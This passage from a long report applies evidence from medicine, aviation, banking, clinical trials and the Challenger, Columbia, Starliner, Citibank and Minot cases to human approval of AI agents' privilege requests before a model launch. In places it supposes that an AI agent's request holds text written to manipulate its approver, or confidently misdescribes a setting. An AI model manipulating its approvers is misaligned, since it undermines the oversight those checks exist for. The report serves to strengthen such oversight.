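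The earlier study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison group, so the checklist's effect can't be separated from the effects of other improvements or of the extra care people take when someone is watching. Deaths fell at the four hospitals in richer countries, which resemble Ontario's more closely, but that fall wasn't statistically significant by itself. Ontario's hospitals also started with much lower rates of death and complications, which left less to improve.

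*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a later trial in Norway that avoided some of these problems. Researchers introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell overall, but that could have been chance. It is therefore likely that the checklist can work but that an order to use it often isn't enough. A company that adds "second approval obtained" to its release checklist should expect something closer to Ontario's result unless it also makes time for the approval and finds out how approvers use that time.

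### Two radiologists and an AI

Breast-cancer screening comes much closer to a true two-person rule. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and give separate verdicts, and a discussion or a third reader settles any disagreement. Both radiologists look at the same image, however, so they can miss the same faint cancer. The task also resembles the review of access requests in that positive cases are rare. Only about 5 in every 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer.

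The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI risk scores could be used to choose which mammograms needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the software also marked suspicious areas.

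In 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Interval cancers are the closest measure of what screening misses, although some grow too late for any reader to have seen them.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
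|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be chance, but the result met the researchers' preset standard for showing that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse.

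Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference may overstate the benefit, because radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced later, and a few might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up can help distinguish between them.

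The single readers in MASAI had an AI's score and sometimes its marks to help them, so the trial doesn't show that one reader alone is as good as two. It also can't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of sending the second reader to the riskiest images. AI help can also mislead readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions, and even the very experienced ones classified only about 46% of those images correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right. In MASAI, the AI was evidently right often enough for its help to outweigh this danger.

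The trial provides real-world evidence for an idea that Turan could only simulate, that people catch more if an automatic system directs their attention to the riskiest cases. But unlike a mammogram, an AI agent's request may well contain text written to influence the reader, so a company that used an AI to decide which requests need a second approver would have to test it on manipulative requests first. As a further precaution taken from MASAI, the company could have one person review every request above a set level of consequence, however low its risk score.

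### Checks that people do and checks they only sign

The same signature covers both the easy and hard parts of a check. At the British children's hospital where researchers recorded each step, nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. An audit that counted signatures would have missed this gap. A company could instead ask each approver what the requested access could overwrite and compare the answer with the system's actual settings.

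Separate verdicts also leave better evidence. A screening programme can measure how often its two radiologists disagree, and when an interval cancer appears, it can check what each of them decided. After a primed double check, the record contains only one independent opinion, though two people signed it. Failed approvals at banks are much the same, with several people signing for a payment that none of them properly examined. If approvers had to submit their answers before seeing each other's, a long run without disagreement would at least be a reason to test them with a planted request.

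Zhao and colleagues describe hospital systems in which barcode scanning completes five of the seven steps of a medication check and warns the nurse when the drug and the patient's record don't match. This saves nurses time, and they find it helpful. But in Sydney, nurses who used an electronic medication system were less likely to do the required double check than those with paper charts, perhaps because they expected the system to catch mistakes.

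Training and reminders may raise the number of checks, but Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of ways to improve adherence, with limited and inconsistent results. Counting documented checks also doesn't show whether the checks got better. Blaming individuals is unlikely to help much, since nurses and physicians in *Opioid Room of Horrors* did about equally badly at the double check. A second approver needs time set aside, enough knowledge of the system to notice a mistake, and a manager who accepts refusals. If no such approver is available at eight in the evening, the request should stay unapproved until one is.

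## Field data on waiting periods and limits set in advance

Leaving a request unapproved until the morning imposes a wait. Governments and banks also impose waits on people who buy guns, sign contracts or move money, and there is some evidence about what these waits achieve. Airlines and medical researchers more often use pre-commitment, setting limits in advance for when a crew should abandon a landing or a committee should stop a trial.

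### Waits against impulse

Some US states make people wait several days between buying a gun and collecting it. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, these laws are meant to prevent impulsive suicides and angry assaults. They also give police time to check whether someone is buying a gun for a person barred from owning one.

Even a short delay could save lives if a suicidal crisis passes before the person gets the gun. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, compared with 53% of attempts by hanging.

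Researchers study waiting periods for buying guns by looking at what happens when a state changes its law. Comparing states that have waiting periods with states that don't would be misleading, because states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7% to 11%, and they also reported a fall in gun homicides. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites the suicide estimate as 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in an average state.

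Later estimates are smaller. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that from the fifth year after a waiting period begins, a state has 2% fewer gun suicides and 1% fewer gun homicides. The 95% interval for suicides runs from 9% fewer to 6% more, so the data are compatible with the lower half of the 2017 range and also with no effect. The same analysis estimates a 5% fall in all firearm deaths. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all firearm deaths, so a 5% fall in the total is hard to reconcile with falls of 2% and 1%, which suggests that the estimates are noisy.

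The evidence on waiting periods is better for suicide than for homicide. A review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* calls the evidence on firearm suicide "moderate". The most effective waits seem to last two to seven days, although some states require up to fourteen.

A waiting period of this kind can only help with a passing impulse, because someone who has planned an act for weeks can wait a few more days. An AI agent that asks for write access in the evening will probably ask again in the morning, but the engineer may be less eager to grant it after a night's sleep.

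### Waits against regret

US law also gives consumers three days to cancel certain contracts. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that must offer this right and reported in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) that few customers use it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014), only five of the businesses said they lost more than 10% of their customers this way. Businesses that told customers about the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations, but cancellations were rare even at those businesses.

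The right to cancel could still help buyers. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. The survey can't rule that out. Sovern adds that the rule costs sellers little, since a sale that nobody cancels requires only some paper.

A more basic problem is that buyers often discover what is wrong with a purchase only after the three days have passed. The launch-eve company would have the same problem if it gave the engineer three days to withdraw her approval, because an overwritten score could go unnoticed for much longer.

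Research at Deakin University in Australia suggests that the default matters. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that people who were offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when the alternative was better by their own standards. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. If the buyer does nothing, a right to cancel leaves the purchase in place, whereas a second opt-in ends it. A company could similarly let an approved request lapse at the end of the wait unless the approver confirms it, so that the agent gets no access if she forgets.

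### Waits against deception

A thief who has a bank customer's login details may try to set up that customer's digital token, the software that authorises payments, on another phone. Singapore's central bank (MAS) and its banking association (ABS) agreed that a new token would take at least 12 hours to start working. They also agreed that when someone asks to change a customer's phone number or email address, the bank would also send a notice to the existing one, which the thief may not control. The customer then has time to see a warning and call the bank. DBS, a Singapore bank, now applies a 12-hour period after a login from a new device as well, according to its *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*.

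Since October 2025, major banks in Singapore have also been able to hold some transactions for 24 hours, or reject them, when an account is being emptied quickly. The Association of Banks in Singapore warned customers in *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) that this would delay some legitimate payments too.

Phishing losses nevertheless rose to S$30.4 million in the first half of 2025, from S$13 million a year earlier, according to police figures reported by Fintech News Singapore. These totals don't show whether the 12-hour wait failed, because in many cases victims had given away their card details and authentication codes, and a delay on new tokens doesn't stop card payments. Thieves may have switched to cards because tokens had become harder to exploit, but the totals can't show that either. A better test would count the new tokens that customers reported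 as fraudulent during the 12 hours. A company that delays privilege changes should likewise record how many requests somebody stopped during the wait, and what that person had found out.

The UK's rules deal with a different fraud, in which the criminal persuades the customer to send the money. An identity check is little help because the customer really is the one paying. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to delay such payments by up to a further 72 hours, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must also need more time to question the customer or a relevant third party, and the delay can't last longer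 than necessary. Banks don't have to use this power. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, says the policy also aims to limit the effect on legitimate payments.

### What should happen during a wait

An AI agent's urgent request is probably most like a suspicious payment. The engineer has the authority to approve it and wants to, but the argument for approving it comes from the agent that made the request, and someone else may know whether that argument is right. The comparison holds even if the agent is honest, because an agent that has misread the error log can sound as confident as one that is misleading her. A call to the person who maintains the test system could expose either problem.

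The bank holds are designed around such a call. On the eve of the launch, the company could start a hold with specific questions, such as whether the setting is wrong and what else write access would expose, and name someone to answer them. The engineer should find that person through the staff directory rather than contact details the agent supplies, much as Singapore's banks use the contact details they already have. The hold could end as soon as the engineer has satisfactory answers.

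A colleague's opinion, like other second checks, is worth waiting for only if it is based on more than the agent's summary. The evidence for waiting so that people can calm down is weaker. Waiting periods for handgun purchases have small and uncertain effects, and in the laboratory bargaining game, waiting a day changed people's decisions for only one kind of prize.

A weakness of the UK approach is that the bank must notice something suspicious before it can hold the payment. A well-written request from an AI agent may not look suspicious, which is another reason to base the wait on how much damage the request could do.

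### The rule for abandoning a landing

Airlines have a rule for pilots who are close to landing and have little time to think. By a fixed height, usually 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft must be "stabilised", meaning lined up with the runway, on the right descent path, at the right speed, and with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it isn't, the pilots must go around, which means stopping the descent, climbing away and usually trying again. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, lists up to eight criteria for a stabilised approach. A typical one limits the rate of descent to 1,000 feet a minute.

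Pilots rarely abandon an approach and go around when the rules require it. Blajev and Curtis (2017) found in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. At the 4% rate, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue to land on about 3,880 of them.

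In August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority reported a rise in the number of unstable approaches that pilots continued to landing. Its *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) says that continuing makes an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. Some of that difference may come from whatever made the approach unstable, such as a gusty wind, which could also cause a hard landing. But such a large difference would be hard to explain entirely this way.

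Most of these landings still end without incident, and the regulator warns that crews and airlines can mistake this for evidence that the margin was acceptable. A company that skips a safety test several times without trouble could make the same mistake.

The number of accidents the rule could prevent is less clear. In older Flight Safety Foundation data, unstable approaches were among the causes of 66% of approach and landing accidents. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* gives 26% for 2016 to 2020. Blajev and Curtis also found that just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had been stable throughout the approach, so a check at 500 feet would not have caught those cases.

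### Why pilots land anyway

Researchers for the Flight Safety Foundation project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. In the previous five years, some pilots had both continued an unstable approach to landing and gone around from another. The researchers randomly chose which of the two events each of these pilots would describe, so the comparison between landings and go-arounds is less affected by differences between cautious and bold pilots.

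Pilots who described a landing rated the risk at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who described a go-around. They rated their own experience as the strongest influence on their decision. They reported slightly more pressure from colleagues and schedules than the other group did, but rated both as weak influences. Fatigue made no significant difference. Looking back, the pilots who described a landing tended to agree that they should have decided otherwise.

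The pilots who went around were also more likely to report wind shear (20% versus 13%), a poor view of the runway (19% versus 10%) and a contaminated runway (12% versus 6%), so part of the gap in perceived risk was probably justified. Memory may also have widened the gap, since a smooth landing can make an approach seem safer afterwards than it felt at the time.

Colleagues and managers also seem to matter. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described a landing. Fewer than half of the pilots who had landed said their company reprimands pilots for continuing an unstable approach.

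The researchers also surveyed 128 airline managers, who knew little about the problem. The few who estimated how often crews across the industry obey the rule gave an average of 20%, about seven times the true rate. Nearly all of their companies had a programme for analysing flight data, yet fewer than half of the managers at those companies reported a compliance rate from it. An AI company may likewise have a complete log of its safety exceptions without knowing how often it grants them.

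Low compliance isn't inevitable, however. A couple of airlines told the researchers privately that their crews went around from almost every unstable approach.

### Whether the limits are too strict

Many pilots think the rule is unrealistic, and they have a reasonable case. In Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2*, a pilot admits he or she continued while still turning onto the final approach, knowing the aircraft would be stable by 400 feet instead of the required 500. The Flight Safety Foundation's guidance was inconsistent. It let pilots who had to circle an airport level their wings as late as 300 feet, and Blajev and Curtis point out that a pilot could easily conclude that 300 feet is safe for other approaches too.

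Going around also has risks. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If pilots had gone around from all 4,000 unstable approaches in the earlier example, there would have been nearly 3,900 more go-arounds and perhaps 390 more of these outcomes. The added risk could be worth taking for the worst approaches, but probably not for an aircraft slightly too fast at 500 feet on its way to a long, dry runway.

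Blajev and Curtis proposed separating the goal from the limit. Pilots would select the final landing settings by 1,000 feet and should be stable by 500 feet, but they may continue if they can correct the problem before the next check. If the aircraft isn't stable at 300 feet, they must go around. The 300-foot limit leaves a margin even for an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, which would lose about 200 feet in the eight seconds its engines might need to reach full power.

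Under the plan, the pilot who isn't flying would also call out "stabilized" or "not stabilized" at 500 feet on every approach, so that speaking up didn't depend on the courage to criticise a captain. Blajev and Curtis also recommended automatic warnings, compliance targets, and a non-punitive follow-up whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach.

Campbell and colleagues used full flight simulators to test lower limits for the US aviation regulator. In two of their experiments, pilots had to land from an unstable starting position. They landed about equally well from 500 and 300 feet, and worse from 100. After a third experiment, in which pilots could go around, 40% of them were still uncomfortable with a 300-foot limit. The simulator had no passengers or schedule, so the results are better evidence of what pilots can correct than of what they would do on a late flight.

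Air Canada has tried a similar reform on real flights, with a goal of 500 feet and a limit of 200. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* claims a 74% reduction in unstable approaches continued to landing, although the rates it gives for 2019 and afterwards, 1.10 and 0.36, imply a 67% reduction. Some of the reduction may come from the lower limit itself, because a crew that stabilised the aircraft at 300 feet would have broken the old rule but not the new one. However, the rate of high-speed landings, which shouldn't depend on the limit, fell by 80%. The airline introduced the reform as the pandemic began, so changes in traffic may have helped.

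The UK Civil Aviation Authority is more wary, saying that a lower height for visual approaches may just lead to rushed approaches and leave less time for a go-around. Air Canada's data provide some evidence against that concern, since aircraft were too high above the descent path less often after the reform.

The regulator also allows a captain to continue an unstable approach if a specific hazard makes going around more dangerous. Schedule pressure doesn't count, and busy airspace alone normally doesn't either. A release rule could define its exceptions the same way and require anyone who wants to skip a test to name the harm that waiting would cause.

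A release checklist could also have both a goal and a limit. For example, the company might aim for a valid test result two days before launch, allow repairs until noon the day before, and postpone the launch if it still has no valid result by then. Under this rule, the failure at six in the evening would already have postponed the launch, and the engineer could consider the agent's request without worrying about nine the next morning.

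### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Pilots have to apply the go-around rule to themselves, but in many clinical trials a separate committee applies the limit. Doctors may see signs that a treatment is harmful while they are still enrolling patients. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) describes the resulting conflict between protecting the next patients from what may be the worse treatment and running the trial long enough to give a definite answer, which benefits future patients.

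A trial of two ways to ventilate patients with severe lung failure shows how the arrangement works. Its monitoring committee consisted of an independent epidemiologist, an intensive-care specialist and a statistician. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, another independent statistician analysed the results for the committee after 172 deaths and again after 344. The people running the trial did not learn the results unless the committee found higher mortality with the new method at p < 0.01.

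The strict threshold guards against false alarms. If the two methods were equally safe, each analysis would have at most a 1% chance of crossing the limit by luck, so the chance that either would cross it is at most 2%. With a threshold of p < 0.05, that combined chance could reach 10%. Unplanned checks are riskier still, because researchers may happen to look when the data are at a random extreme. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to report why a trial stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played. A similar record for each safety exception would show whether the people who wanted the launch also decided to skip the test.

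Trials do sometimes stop because of such rules. *Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* reviews trials in which more patients died with the new treatment. Eight of ten stopped early because of potential harm, and all but two had independent boards and stopping rules set in advance. This proportion isn't comparable to the 3% figure for pilots, because the review included only trials that had turned out badly. One trial without an independent board also stopped early, so stopping early doesn't always require a board.

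Still, the committee has advantages that a flight crew lacks. Its members aren't trying to finish the trial, they see results that the investigators don't, and they have time to discuss them. Pilots at 500 feet can't consult a committee, which is one reason Blajev and Curtis favour automatic warnings. The company deciding on the eve of its launch is in a position closer to the trial's, since it has hours rather than seconds. It could send test results first to someone outside the launch team who has the power to postpone the launch. That person would have to be on duty the evening before, because a committee that meets only a few times during a trial couldn't respond at eight o'clock that night.

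## Investigations of accidents and losses outside AI

An investigation can establish the order of events, what each person knew and the reasons each person gave. Experiments and field statistics rarely offer that kind of detail. On the night before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, engineers spent hours arguing for a postponement, and the commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the argument almost minute by minute.

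An accident investigation can show how a check failed, but not how often it fails, because nobody investigates an uneventful launch. George Hardy, one of the NASA managers involved in the argument over whether to launch Challenger, testified that it was much like many earlier discussions about whether a Shuttle was ready to fly. If so, most such discussions were followed by a safe flight. Witnesses also give their accounts after learning the outcome, and often have careers to protect.

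### A launch constraint waived flight after flight

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. When gas burned some of the rings, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. After a cold launch in January 1985, soot got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol told NASA that this was "not desirable" but "acceptable".

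In June 1985, an inspection of a nozzle joint from an April flight showed that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition blocked every launch until engineers had either resolved the problem or shown why it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights and for Challenger's final flight.

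Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint obliged Marshall to present the latest data at a review before each flight and to check that any damage was still within past experience. On that reading, the constraint did not require a repair. Mulloy had imposed the constraint, interpreted it and waived it himself. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle programme's senior managers, but they apparently knew nothing about this one.

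The constraint also applied only to nozzle joints, while the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, which connects two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if Marshall's analysis had proved wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

Six safe landings were weak evidence that the waivers were sound. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all six would have landed safely 53% of the time.

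### The teleconference

Challenger was due to launch at 9:38 on the morning of 28 January 1986, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah raised concerns about the cold with Marshall's managers by phone at 5:45 the evening before. Judson Lovingood, the deputy head of Marshall's Shuttle office, thought the engineers were recommending a delay and wanted to alert the managers above Marshall. Stanley Reinartz, the head of the office, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert those managers.

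The Rogers Commission reports that a second call began at 8:45. Thiokol's engineers presented their data, and Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. Hardy was "appalled" at Thiokol's position but said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the Shuttle from flying until April.

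At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued for delay again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, called for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers.

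At 11:00, Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. The managers there told him it wasn't his concern, but that they would pass on his points as advice.

The objection never reached the people in charge of the launch. Around 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the Shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning, they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

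The procedure required two parties to approve the launch, since Thiokol had to recommend it and NASA had to accept the recommendation, but each relied on the other's judgment. Hardy was relying on Thiokol to say no, and Thiokol dropped its objection after hearing NASA's reaction to its advice. Marshall's director was then reassured by their agreement.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that evening it tried to prove that they would fail, and couldn't. The same could happen just before an AI model's launch if a manager asked an engineer to show why an agent shouldn't have write access. A company can settle this in advance with a rule against granting exceptions when the evidence is inconclusive.

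The engineers weakened their case by concentrating on flights with damaged rings, and somebody on the call pointed out that one of those had launched at 75°F. The Commission later counted the flights without damage as well. Rings were damaged on every launch below 61°F, but on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. Leaving out the flights without damage had hidden this pattern, and learning only from accidents carries the same risk.

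### Vaughan's account

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the verdict was that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. In the simpler popular version, managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

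The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that version in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (its conclusions are discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Vaughan described a cycle that repeated for years. Engineers saw damage they hadn't predicted, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and formally accepted the risk. When the Shuttle returned safely, the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next surprise. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Each step was small, and people mostly followed NASA's procedures, including the one for waivers. The result looks like reckless rule-breaking only to an outsider who compares the last step with the original design.

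Schedule pressure also matters in this account, but mainly because it had already shaped what people considered a good enough reason to stop, so nobody had to weigh lives against a launch date that night. Marshall's managers expected a quantitative argument, but Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a judgment about what they meant.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers gamble because of a deadline, moving the deadline should help. If the standard has drifted, even careful people with plenty of time will approve the launch. Vaughan's account explains the waivers better, since they went through on flight after flight without dispute. It explains the half hour off the line less well, because Thiokol's engineers did recognise the danger, and their managers overruled them soon after the customer complained.

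A team can easily miss its own drift from a safety rule. A release manager who compares tonight's exception with the last one will usually see a small difference, so the request form should show the new exception next to the original rule.

### Columbia and the technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the wing photographed in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. A computer model predicted serious damage, but the engineers who ran it discounted the result, partly because the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris used to validate the model. They may have been right to doubt the prediction, but discounting it left them with no good estimate, and managers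 still heard that the foam posed no threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return, killing seven people.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". In *CAIB recommendations* (2003), the board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and every waiver of them.

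Besides handling waivers, the authority would independently verify launch readiness and decide which events counted as anomalies, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The power to classify anomalies matters because an event's label determines which procedures follow. Aldrich had testified after Challenger that Marshall never classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he never heard about it through the anomaly-tracking system. An AI company has the same problem if the launch team can call a failed safety test a "tooling issue".

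The board's argument is persuasive, but it rests on two disasters in 113 flights, and there was no Shuttle programme with such an authority to compare against. NASA set one up in its Chief Engineer's office, and SpaceRef reported that the group overseeing the Shuttle's return to flight was satisfied. The authority could now refuse a waiver, and it had no launch date of its own to meet.

### Whether the independence lasted

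NASA still had technical authorities when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, two astronauts, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA and Boeing then disagreed for weeks about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. It landed empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

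NASA released an independent investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026. Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident, quotes a passage from it in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026). The technical authorities and other NASA groups felt the programme undervalued or ignored their input, and NASA's governance had to step in before anyone did the extra analysis they wanted. Interviewees thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some also felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, which is the reversal Lund had described almost forty years earlier.

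Independence was even weaker before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving why they overheated. The programme had spent 41 months of the preceding five years within six months of a scheduled launch date. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator blamed more than thirty scheduled launch attempts for cumulative pressure and decision fatigue. A deadline that keeps slipping by a few weeks may be worse than one that holds, because the team is always preparing for an imminent launch.

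Roulette reports from the investigation that NASA was reluctant to challenge Boeing, partly because it feared the company would drop out of the programme. In the earlier case, the contractor, Thiokol, had given in to NASA.

Starliner's flight qualified as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, because of the loss of control and the cost, which was about a hundred times the threshold. That category requires an independent investigation. NASA didn't declare a mishap after the docking, and according to Isaacman, concern for Starliner's reputation influenced that choice. The programme at first investigated itself. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel said that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. The panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, as NASA acknowledged.

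Isaacman could be frank more easily than those who made the decisions. He took office after the flight and, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), had twice flown in SpaceX's rival capsule. But the investigators interviewed 66 people and finished their report before he arrived.

So the independence partly lasted. The technical authorities could not stop a crewed flight from launching with a poorly understood thruster problem, but they did get more analysis before the return. That analysis mattered because another thruster failed on the way down, and losing one more would have killed anyone aboard. Unlike the Shuttle's engineers, they also had another spacecraft that could bring the crew home. Some interviewees thought that managers with a Shuttle background overlooked this and treated a return in Starliner as the only real option.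 Approvers will find it easier to refuse a launch if the company has already prepared an alternative, such as keeping the previous model in service.

### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money instead. Some lenders refused to return it, and Citibank sued. Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 decision, which let those lenders keep about $500 million, contains an unusually detailed account of the failed approval. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2022 on a question of law that doesn't affect that account.

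Citibank's software couldn't easily pay the interest alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed at the bank. According to the bank's manual, diverting the principal required changing three fields.

Three people had to approve the payment. A contractor in India entered it and changed only one of the three fields, the one labelled "principal". A second contractor checked the entry, then emailed a Citibank manager in Delaware for final approval, saying the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager replied that it looked good. Furman found that all three believed changing that one field was enough.

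As the second contractor completed the payment, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with an option to continue. The warning did not include the amount. It would also have been accurate for a correct payment, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The contractor continued, and staff noticed the error the next day.

The three approvers shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added nothing. This was an extreme case of correlated misses, even though nobody skipped an approval or overruled an objection. The email made matters worse because it described what the manager would find, much as nurses at the Sydney hospital told a colleague the name of the drug.

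A person who knew nothing about the three fields could have caught the mistake if one line had stated that the bank was about to send out $894 million. A permission prompt from an AI agent can fail in the same way if it lists the settings that will change but not the effect of changing them. The software, not the agent, should calculate that effect, because an agent that has misunderstood a setting will also describe its effect wrongly.

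### Six warheads at Minot

In 2007, the US Air Force was retiring a type of nuclear cruise missile and flying the missiles, without their warheads, from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews had already moved more than 200. On 29 August, they loaded twelve more under the wings of a B-52 bomber, and the six under the left wing still had nuclear warheads.

An Air Force investigation and a Defense Science Board task force, which reported in February 2008, found how this got past several layers of checks. Planners had replaced one set of six missiles with another, but the schedule that crews used in the storage bunker didn't show the change. The crew there was supposed to inspect every missile but did not finish. A towing crew arrived early and took the missiles away without doing its own check. The control centre cleared them without looking up their status. Before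 take-off, the bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles on the right, which were unarmed, and signed for all twelve.

The bomber stood overnight at Minot, and then for about nine hours at Barksdale, without the guards that nuclear weapons require. A crew unloading it at Barksdale then noticed that some of the missiles looked different, about 36 hours after the warheads had left the bunker.

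The people at Citibank did their checks but shared a mistake, whereas several people at Minot skipped the check, and each could assume that somebody else had done it. This is closer to the shirking Sagan warned about than to a common-mode error, although the outdated schedule also misled the crews. Another signer would probably have skipped the check too. A physical barrier, such as storing armed and unarmed missiles in separate buildings, doesn't depend on anyone's diligence.

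It is hard to know how unusual that day was. Crews may have skipped the same checks on many earlier shipments, and nobody would have noticed as long as the missiles were unarmed.

### Shared failures and different remedies

| | Warning beforehand | Required checks | Deadline pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers opposed the launch | Done, but senior managers never heard the objection | Strong |
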